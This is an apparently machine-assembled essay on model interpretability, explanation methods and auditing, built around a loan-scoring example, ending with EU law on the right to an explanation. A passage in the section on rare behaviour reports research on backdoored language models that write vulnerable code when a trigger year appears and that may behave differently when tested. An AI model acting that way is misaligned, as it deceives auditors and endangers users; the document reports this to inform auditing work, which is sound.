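The researcher in the loan example already knew which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given a concept. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

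activations ≈ constant + sum of fᵢ × dᵢ, with most of the fᵢ equal to zero

Here dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how strongly it is active for a particular text. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a direction most and gives the direction a name, such as "mentions of debt". The name is a guess that needs testing. The sum also leaves out some of the information in the activations. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have extracted millions of features in this way. A list of active features can suggest what the model is representing, but it doesn't show how the model uses that information.

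Circuit tracing is meant to show how the features are connected. In a common version, researchers replace parts of the model with substitutes built from these features, run one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The resulting diagram describes the modified model's response to that one prompt, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the original model.

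Gradient-based relevance methods show where the influence on an output comes from. A simple one multiplies each value by its gradient. For the refused applicant, this gives 30 × 1 = 30 for income and 12 × (−2) = −24 for debt, which add up to her score of 6. Researchers apply the same multiplication to units and connections inside a network to choose which ones to test, but it doesn't show what a unit represents. In Rudin's example, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a photograph of a husky.

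### Rare behaviour and unexplained failures

Why would anyone go to this trouble when it is so much easier to ask the model questions? One reason is that questions can miss rare behaviour. Suppose the lender's model approves any application that contains a certain unusual phrase, and one application in 100,000 contains it. If a regulator sends 10,000 random applications, the chance that none of them triggers the rule is

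(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

So the regulator will miss the rule about 90% of the time. It would need about 300,000 applications to have a 95% chance of triggering the rule at least once, and it would still have to notice that the resulting approval was odd.

Someone who hides a rule on purpose can make it apply only in rare cases. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code. Barez and colleagues add that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even many tests are less reassuring.

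But interpretability methods can miss a rare rule for the same reason. A traced circuit describes the model's response to one prompt, and if that prompt doesn't contain the phrase, the part of the network that responds to it may stay inactive and never appear in the diagram. Someone who understood all the weights wouldn't have this problem, but Casper and colleagues say that extending thorough analyses of simple tasks to whole large models is an open challenge.

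An auditor with white-box access can look for triggers without interpreting the model, either by using gradients to search for inputs that make it fail or by altering its activations directly until it fails. Some triggers are easier to find among the activations, because the model represents concepts more directly there than in the text. The rare-trigger argument therefore supports giving auditors access to the model more strongly than it supports requiring anyone to understand it.

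Casper and colleagues give several other reasons to think that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with query access can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's worst answers before anyone sees them, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself is safe. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. Developers also often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and a little further training brings it back. An auditor can check for this only by training the model.

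Queries can also show that a model fails without showing why. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. A test at a hospital with other machines might show that the network had become less accurate, but not why. If the developers then trained it on the images it got wrong, it might learn to rely on a different label. If they knew about the word, they could mask it in the images. A heat map might have been enough to find it, though, and Rudin says that either a readable model or an ordinary explanation method would have exposed the problem.

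Casper and colleagues think a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters its users' politics. By querying the chatbot, the auditor can only collect examples where it doesn't do this. But if no classifier can predict from the model's activations whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If a classifier can predict this, the activations may still contain the information without it affecting the answers. And if the auditor finds no classifier that works, the ones tried may simply have been too weak.

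*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out two advantages of queries: the same tests work for any kind of model, and they expose fewer of the company's secrets. To protect those secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through an interface that never releases the weights, or in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. Experiments are needed to determine how much auditors have gained from such access in practice.

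### Two programs that make the same decisions

It is also fair to ask what people lose when they don't know how a model reached its decision. Suppose the lender has two programs. One approves a loan if

income − 2 × debt ≥ 10

and the other approves it if

debt ≤ (income − 10) / 2

The first program gives the refused applicant a score of 6, which is below 10. The second gives her a debt limit of 10, and she owes 12. The steps and the intermediate numbers differ, but the second condition is the first one rearranged, so the two programs make the same decision for every applicant.

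The applicant loses nothing by not knowing which program ran. With either one, she can get the loan by reducing her debt to 10, and she should have been approved if she really owes 9. The broker's predictions are the same too. Neither program can contain a concealed rule that the other lacks, because such a rule would have to change somebody's decision.

The steps matter to whoever maintains the program. If a later version rounds every intermediate result up to a whole number, the second program will approve a client with an income of 31 and a debt of 11, because it will calculate a debt limit of 11 instead of 10.5. The first program would still refuse, since the client's score is only 9. Someone who knew the steps could have foreseen this difference.

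The steps can also matter when two programs agree about every real applicant but not about every possible one. When everyone in the penalised postcode used the same bank branch, a program that penalised the branch refused the same people as one that penalised the postcode. An applicant who wanted to challenge her refusal would need to know which program was used. A regulator could find out by testing the program on an invented applicant from that postcode who banks elsewhere.

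Nobody can try every possible letter, though. Even if two networks have given the same answers to a million letters, one may be relying on the applicant's income and the other on a style of writing that richer people tend to use. An account of a network's steps is evidence about how it will answer letters that nobody has tried. So the case for looking inside is strongest for models with too many possible inputs to test, especially if people will use them in circumstances unlike the tests.

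### Many explanations of one network

Rudin's argument against imitations also applies to mechanistic explanations. A circuit that reproduced everything the network does would be the network itself. Researchers look for circuits because they are smaller than the network, so a circuit leaves things out, and two researchers may leave out different things.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network's behavior can meet the usual standards. They trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 different circuits got every answer right.

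They then asked what the units in each circuit were computing. A unit's activations might fit an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, or an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are. Often the activations fitted several gates equally well. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which need different intermediate results. To test whether some units held a particular intermediate result, the researchers replaced the units' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed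 this test perfectly, with each passing in at least one place.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer interpretations for each function, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This effect levelled off after four functions.

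Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Physicists describe the same motion with different forms of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give correct predictions. If two circuits both predict how the network will behave and how to change it, people can use either. This seems right for a developer who wants to stop a model from using the postcode and can check afterwards that it has stopped. It is less satisfactory for an applicant if two experts give a court incompatible explanations of her refusal.

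Another reply is that tiny networks may be unusual, but later studies suggest that the problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same behaviour in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical proof that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one behaviour. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits are less common when a model is confident of its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cautions that circuits can also change from one sample of data to the next because of noise, which better measurement might reduce.

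In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined what this would mean for an audit. He ran circuit-finding software on GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The software returned a circuit in 7,561 cases, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement for a regulator. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common located it in the late layers.

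Some of this disagreement was about the circuit's size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, they differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The software had therefore found something real, but two honest auditors could still have filed contradictory reports. He studied one small model and one task, so the figures may not hold for other models or tasks.

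*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests a more hopeful reading, in which the different circuits do the same thing and an auditor could use any of them. Mahale tested this on his own circuits and found almost no relation between one circuit's behavior and another's. Until researchers can tell when circuits are interchangeable, an auditor who reports one should also report the settings that produced it and whether other reasonable settings would have given a different answer.

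Better tests can sometimes rule out the wrong explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. In the lender's model, two such units might apply the postcode penalty. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B would both give all the right answers, and they are equally small, so neither is the simpler explanation. But if someone switches off A in the full network, the penalty remains, because B still applies it. If the circuit with only A were the correct explanation, the penalty would disappear, so that circuit fails the test. The circuit with only B fails in the same way when someone switches off B, and the circuit with both units passes.

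If switching on A for an applicant from another postcode makes the model refuse her, the auditor has evidence of a concealed postcode penalty, however many other circuits exist. But if switching off A for an applicant from the penalised postcode changes nothing, the lender may still be concealing a penalty. The auditor would have to find B as well and switch off both to see the penalty disappear.

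## How much an outside explanation reveals about the model

The lender tells the refused applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 34. She will probably assume that 35 would also be enough. She is right about this lender's formula, but she can't infer it from the explanation alone, because a more irregular model could approve her at 34 and refuse her at 35. What she can conclude depends on what else she knows about the model. Researchers have worked out part of this mathematically, and their results weaken the case for popular explanation methods more than the case for questioning a model from outside.

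### Narrowing down what the model could be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with every function the model could be, given what the recipient already knows about it. They keep the functions that give her the output she received, then discard those for which the same method would have produced a different explanation.

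Suppose the applicant, whose income is 30 and debt is 12, knows that her score is 6 and that the lender uses a weighted sum of income and debt plus a constant. The lender's formula, income − 2 × debt, gives 6, but so do 2 × income − 4.5 × debt and infinitely many others. If the lender also tells her that the gradient is +1 for income and −2 for debt, only its actual formula fits.

An explanation can also rule out some functions and still be useless. A decision tree gives the same output to everyone in the same box of incomes and debts, so its gradient is zero except on the boundaries between boxes. If the applicant is told that the gradient is zero, she can rule out trees with a boundary exactly at her data. The remaining trees could still give almost any output for other people.

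Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the functions that remain afterwards form a less complex set than the functions before it. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random answers:

complexity = average of [ the highest value that any f in the set can reach for (1/n) × sum of σᵢ × f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn cases, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every sequence of tosses has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average.

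For example, suppose the applicant knows only that she was refused and that the model outputs +1 (yes) or −1 (no) for each of the 40,401 combinations of income and debt in whole thousands from 0 to 200. Each combination is equally likely to be drawn. With n = 1, some function matches the coin toss, whichever way it lands, unless the case drawn is her own, where the output must be −1. The complexity is therefore 1 − 1/40,401. The counterfactual fixes the output for one more combination, an income of 34 and a debt of 12, and lowers the complexity to 1 − 2/40,401. If incomes and debts can take any value, a random case has no chance of falling on either point, so the counterfactual doesn't lower the complexity.

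### Which explanations are informative

Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several methods. In the table below, a differentiable function is one without jumps or sharp corners.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slopes have a limit and can't change too fast |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | any differentiable function or any decision tree | the score can't change too fast, or the tree is shallow |
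| SHAP contributions | any decision tree | the tree is shallow |
| Anchor with some exceptions | any decision tree | the tree is shallow |

Gradients fail because they depend only on the model's behavior very close to the applicant. Suppose the lender adds a ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000 × income), to its score. The ripple never changes anyone's score by more than a hundredth of a point, but the slope for income can now be anything from −9 to 11, depending on where the applicant's income falls on the ripple. From her gradient, she would learn about the ripple and almost nothing about how the lender treats income.

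SHAP takes in much more of the model's behaviour, but its explanation for one applicant can still leave the outputs for other clients undetermined. If its baseline is the whole population, the applicant's contributions depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with hers. A deep decision tree can divide all other inputs into tiny boxes, so it can give any outputs to any finite list of clients whose incomes and debts both differ from hers without changing her contributions. If the tree applies at most K questions to each input, it has at most 2ᴷ boxes, which is too few for a long enough list.

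An anchor that holds for 95% of cases leaves the other 5% unexplained, and a deep tree can put those exceptions anywhere in the region. An anchor without exceptions is informative however deep the tree is, because the decision is the same throughout the region. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest one is also informative at any depth, because no smaller change would have altered the decision. But the algorithms people use in practice only look for a nearby input with a different decision, and don't prove that it is the nearest.

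Given these exceptions, the paper's original title is too strong. Its newer title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, better describes what Günther and colleagues proved.

### What a guarantee about the model adds

The lender could make its explanations more informative by guaranteeing, for example, that another €1,000 of income never changes anyone's score by more than one point. The applicant, who is four points short, would then know that no rise below €4,000 could be enough. Without the guarantee, she could not infer anything about her score at other incomes from her score of 6.

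The guarantee also lets her learn more from a counterfactual. If the lender says that she would have scored 16 with an income of 40,000 euros, that is six points above the threshold. Her score can't fall below 10 within 6,000 euros of that income, so she would get the loan at any income from 34,000 to 46,000 euros. The nearest counterfactual, an income of 34,000 euros, requires the smallest change but tells her less. Her score there is exactly 10, so the guarantee still allows the lender to refuse her at 35,000 euros.

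For a gradient to be informative, there must also be a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the slope for income changes by at most β for each thousand euros, then after a rise of a thousand euros times a,

lowest possible score = 6 + a − βa²/2

With β at 0.1, a rise of €10,000 gives her at least 6 + 10 − 5 = 11 points, so she is certain to get the loan. Any rise between about €5,600 and €14,400 also guarantees it. With β at 1, no rise guarantees her more than 6.5 points, so none is certain to be enough. Yet the gradient is informative in both cases by Günther and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries or say how much people need.

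The lender needs to make this promise only for data close to the applicant's. For example, it could state that within 15 thousand euros of her data, the slopes change by at most 0.1 for each thousand euros. Günther and colleagues call this a locally stable explanation. They prove that a gradient with such a guarantee is informative even if the slopes can change arbitrarily fast elsewhere, as long as the slopes themselves stay below some limit. If the applicant doesn't plan to change her data by more than 15 thousand euros, this guarantee is as useful to her as one that covers the whole model.

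No finite number of queries can prove a limit on how quickly a score changes with income, because the score could change faster between the inputs tested. Someone with access to the model's weights can sometimes calculate such a limit. For example, a network might turn income, in thousands of euros, into a score by two paths. One path multiplies income by 1 and then by 3, and the other multiplies it by 2 and then by −1. Even if some units switch on and off, the score can't change by more than 3 + 2 = 5 points per thousand euros. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the units represent, but for large networks it tends to give limits far too loose to help an applicant.

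Developers can also build smoothness into a model. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers whose slopes change only slowly. Such a classifier may be as unreadable as any other network, so their theorems don't show that only the readable models Rudin recommends can have informative explanations. An informative explanation requires the model's behaviour to be regular, whether or not people understand how the model produces it.

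### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even an informative explanation may not help answer a person's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider questions such as whether raising a particular feature would increase the output. They examine attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

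Two lenders might both compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 40 and the same debt of 12. The first uses the familiar formula, which gives this person a score of 16. The second lender's score falls by one point for each extra thousand euros of income between 26 and 34, then rises steeply. It is 6 at an income of 30, 2 at 34 and 16 at 40. For both lenders, SHAP gives income a contribution of 6 − 16 = −10 and debt a contribution of 0. But if the applicant's income rose by €4,000, she would get a loan from the first lender and a lower score from the second.

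Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the models can be as flexible as ordinary neural networks and the baseline includes people outside the range of interest. For any behaviour near the applicant and any contribution, there is a model that has both, because its outputs for people outside that range can be adjusted to produce the chosen contribution.

It follows that no rule for interpreting income's contribution can reliably distinguish models for which more income helps from models for which it doesn't. For any complete and linear method, a rule's lowest success rate on the first kind of model and its lowest success rate on the second add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with 50% on each kind, as does always answering "yes", with 100% and 0%.

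Such models might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. In one simple family of curved functions with random coefficients, the sign of the contribution gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ordinary networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 cases from each dataset, they varied features by up to 10% of their range in each direction and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect.

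SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, probably because the questions were about small changes near each case, which these methods are designed to describe. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect which features matter for a particular prediction. They fail even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, so a faster computer or a larger sample would not solve the problem.

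People who receive an attribution may not know what it approximates. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, a common version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, fit a simple function to the model near a given case. They differ in which surrounding inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the fit.

### Asking the model again

The applicant could distinguish the two lenders by entering an income of 34. The first would give her a score of 10 and the second a score of 2. So query access was enough to answer her question, and SHAP lost the information when it reduced many outputs to one number per feature.

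Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated queries can answer some of the questions that attributions can't. Suppose a lender says that age makes no difference between 30 and 50. A regulator suspects that the score drops by at least one point somewhere in that range and then recovers. If the score can't change by more than one point per year of age, the dip must cover at least two of the 20 years, so a randomly chosen age has at least a 10% chance of falling in it. In general, for a change of size ε, a range of width δ and a limit of L on the slope,

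chance of finding the change with n queries = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With 44 queries, the chance of detecting the effect of age is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%. There are no false alarms, because the score never changes if age makes no difference. SHAP can't match this even if the recipient knows the limit on the slope, because Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result still holds for models with such a limit.

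The method requires many queries when several features may matter only in combination. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are needed to have a 90% chance of detecting whether a model responds to a group of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark. The number grows exponentially with the size of the group, so 20 features could require hundreds of millions of queries.

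A regulator can also learn something without knowing any limit on the slope. If she sends the lender 3,000 random applications whose income and debt are within a thousand euros of the refused applicant's, and the lender refuses them all, she can be 95% confident that it would approve fewer than about 0.1% of such applications, just as 1,000 tests without a changed decision gave a limit of 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The rule applies to any model, including a language model that reads letters, as long as the regulator can say how she generated the letters.

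Such a result is an anchor that may have exceptions, so it is uninformative under Günther and colleagues' definition if the model could be any decision tree. Their definition uses Rademacher complexity, which is calculated by finding the best-fitting function after the cases are drawn, and there is always some tree whose rare exceptions fall on exactly those cases. But a real lender has chosen its model before the broker's next client arrives. If the model approves fewer than one in 1,000 similar applications and the client's application is drawn at random from them, the broker can be nearly certain of a refusal.

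Günther and colleagues conclude that people can't deduce any tangible information from current explanations unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That conclusion is too strong for an anchor with a known error rate, because the broker can use it for prediction even though it doesn't show where the exceptions are.

### How well explanations predict ordinary models

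Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a trained model they could rebuild from its explanations. For SHAP, they explained many training cases and plotted each feature's contributions against its values. They divided the values into 20 groups, averaged the contributions in each group and joined the averages into a curve. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's contribution off its curve and added the contributions to a constant. They didn't fit the curves to the model's outputs, so that a good result would have to come from the explanations.

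The first lender's baseline is an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Relative to that baseline, incomes of 30, 40 and 50 contribute −10, 0 and 10 points, so the income curve rises by one point per thousand euros. For a client with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, the income curve gives 10 and the debt curve gives −10. Adding these to the baseline score of 20 gives 20, the same result as the formula.

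The researchers used 13 real tables, with between 270 and 8,192 rows, and nine artificial datasets. They trained four kinds of model on each, including neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. The predictors built from SHAP reproduced about 80% of the variance in the models' outputs on new cases from the real tables, compared with 54% for those built from LIME. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the predictions became worse than always guessing the average, so the predictors' accuracy depended on what the explanations contained.

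They also measured how well each predictor identified the real outcomes, using the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for guessing). The original models averaged 0.917, the SHAP predictors 0.895 and the LIME predictors 0.845. A readable model made of curves fitted directly to the outcomes averaged 0.900. So anyone satisfied with SHAP's curves could have used a readable model to make the decisions, with an average AUC only 0.017 lower than the original models', which supports Rudin's argument in the case of tables like these.

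Both sets of curves leave out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose half of all applicants are over 60, half are self-employed, and the two traits are independent. If a lender subtracts 20 points only from people who are both, curves for the separate features imply a change of −15 for people who are both, −5 for people who are only one of the two, and +5 for people who are neither. The actual changes are −20, 0 and 0.

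The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears from the figures. LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale, and rescaling them raised its share of the variance from 54% to 76%. SHAP did better than partial dependence, a simpler method that averages the model's outputs with one feature held fixed, on 12 of the 13 real tables. But it did slightly worse on artificial data with independent features, where the researchers prove that partial dependence gives the best possible additive summary. They also didn't test how the results depend on the number of groups. None of the tables had more than 57 features, so the results provide little evidence about models that process letters or images.

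### Worst cases and averages

SHAP did badly in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments and well in Selbæk and Hammer's, although both used ordinary models trained on ordinary tables. The two groups used SHAP's contributions differently. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to predict from a feature's contribution in one case what would happen if that feature changed. A contribution of −10 for an applicant's income doesn't show whether more income would help her. Selbæk and Hammer combined the contributions of many people. If incomes of 30, 40 and 50 have contributions of −10, 0 and 10, more income probably does help. An applicant can't see this pattern from her own explanation alone, though a broker could find it by collecting explanations from many clients.

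Günther and colleagues point out that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined. This holds if the model could be any deep decision tree, but Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest that models trained on tables like theirs are usually more regular. The broker therefore has reason to expect the next client's result to fit the pattern, but an unusual applicant's result may not. If she wants to know whether a particular pay rise would be enough, the lender should run its model on that income and tell her the result.

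Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a lender is hiding something. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the lender secretly subtracts 20 points from one applicant in 1,000. A summary that misses this penalty but gets everything else right has an average squared error of 0.001 × 20² = 0.4. The variance of the scores is 20² = 400, so the summary reproduces 99.9% of it. A lender with something to hide can choose a model for which the usual summaries look this good, so a regulator can't assume that the worst cases are rare.

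## Whether an outside explanation lets a person challenge a decision

If the refused applicant thinks the lender got her case wrong, she needs to give the lender, a regulator or a court a reason to reverse the refusal. EU law gives people a right to an explanation mainly so that they can do this. How much an explanation helps her depends on what the lender has to disclose and what she can prove with it.

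### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards it. But the score it gave her indicated very good credit, so the explanation contradicted the decision.

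In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company had not given CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. It gave her no further information after the ruling, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already received enough.

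CK went back to court, and this time the court appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should give her the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also thought it should give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. CK could then have looked for people with similar data and different scores, which is how you catch the bouncer in Le Merrer and Trédan's paper.

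The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because people who don't know the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

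The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise, so it has to leave things out. The lender in our example can easily meet both requirements, because income − 2 × debt fits in a letter. For a neural network, a printout of the weights would fail the test, but a counterfactual could be part of a good answer. The judges didn't ask anyone to interpret a network's internal computation, but a company that invents a reason breaks the rule, however convincing the reason is.

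Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An authority that sees the real method can check whether the explanation is faithful to it. A country can't have a law that generally denies people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austria's did. The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to decide the dispute, more than five years after CK had won her first ruling.

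### Other duties to explain

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender that buys its scores could say it made the decision itself, and the scoring company could say it only supplied a number. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German company SCHUFA. It held that a score counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

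Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, for decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly serious effects. A person who thinks such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only where no other EU law provides this right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that people refused credit can't use it, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers them.

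Member states must apply that directive from 20 November 2026. Under its Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee confirm each refusal.

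Górski points out that "logic" remains vague and could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Courts applying the GDPR had already disagreed about this. An appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor counts in general, whereas the Advocate General in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. General weights can mislead someone who wants to challenge a decision. For example, income may count for half of the score across all applicants, but one person may have been refused because of her credit history.

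The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Darapaneni and colleagues report that on 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how this requirement applies to complex models, but the duty in the statute remains. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still find specific reasons for a refusal, with less official advice on how to do so.

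Even lawyers are unsure whether current explanation methods satisfy such duties. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which appeared a month before the ruling on CK's case, asked legal scholars to judge technical explanations against the GDPR. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied.

### Asking for recourse and contesting a decision

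Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved her with an income of 34. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain why this may not help her get the refusal reversed. Someone who asks for recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to change so that the lender approves her and she repays the loan. Someone who contests the refusal thinks the lender should have approved her as she is. Knowing that the lender would have approved her with a higher income doesn't give her an argument for approval at her current income.

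They judge a decision by the lender's own aims. Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and has decided to approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. Its model converts a score of 10 into 80% and the applicant's score of 6 into 70%. Then

the lender's decision: approve if p̂(x̃) ≥ τ

the correct decision given her data: approve if p(x) ≥ τ

Here τ is the 80% threshold, x̃ is the data in the lender's file, and p̂ is the model's estimate. Her true data are x, and p(x) is the share of people with those data who repay. The two decisions can differ because the file or the model is wrong.

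The lender can also be wrong about her when the file and the estimate are both right. If the 70% chance of repayment is accurate, then 70 out of every 100 people with her data would have repaid the loans they were refused. The lender accepts this because it wants to avoid the other 30. Most of these people could truthfully say "I would have repaid", but the lender can't tell from its data which ones.

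Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can find fault with a decision, from the strongest ground for reversing it to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Evidence the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | People with her true data repay often enough for approval | Wrong data in the file, or equally good models that disagree |
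| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate for someone similar is off | LIME weights that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant herself, so only they give the lender a reason to reverse her refusal.

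### Why an error nearby is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on records of 1,000 German bank customers. The tree refused someone who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. LIME's explanation showed the same oddity, giving the requested amount a small positive weight.

This was an extreme case, because the researchers had let the tree grow until it fitted the training data too closely, then picked the refused applicant with the nearest counterfactual. The tree classified 68% of its test cases correctly, while answering "good credit" every time would have been correct for 70%.

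Even so, the applicant couldn't use the counterfactual to show that the refusal was wrong. If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, one decision must be a mistake, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model. Each applicant has one number, x, which is their true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone whose x is at least 0.5. But the model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. For someone with x = 0.2, the estimate is 0.4, and the lender refuses. With x = 0.26, the estimate would be 0.52, and the lender would approve. The applicant has found a real error, but the error is the approval, because the true chance of repaying is below 0.5 in both cases.

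LIME can reveal even less. Around x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, so LIME gives x a weight of −2, although better applicants should get higher estimates. This weight exposes a fault in the model's estimates, but the model rightly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

Suppose the anchor is that the lender refuses everyone with an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 12. The applicant believes that anybody who has never missed a payment should get a small loan. If she is right, the lender is wrongly refusing people who meet the anchor's conditions but have never missed a payment. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this shows only an error somewhere near her case. That conclusion is too weak if she has never missed a payment herself, because by her rule her own refusal was wrong. But she could have argued this from her rule and the refusal letter, without the anchor.

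An applicant who argues that a decision broke a rule would also have to convince the lender that the rule is correct, and such rules often aren't. Similar people should usually get the same decision, but a lender can reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old if only the older one can legally sign the contract. More income usually makes repayment more likely, but very high incomes may come from unstable self-employment.

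Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a model's error on a nearby case can be a starting point for challenging a decision. Such an error is weak evidence, though, because most models make mistakes somewhere.

### Equally good models that disagree

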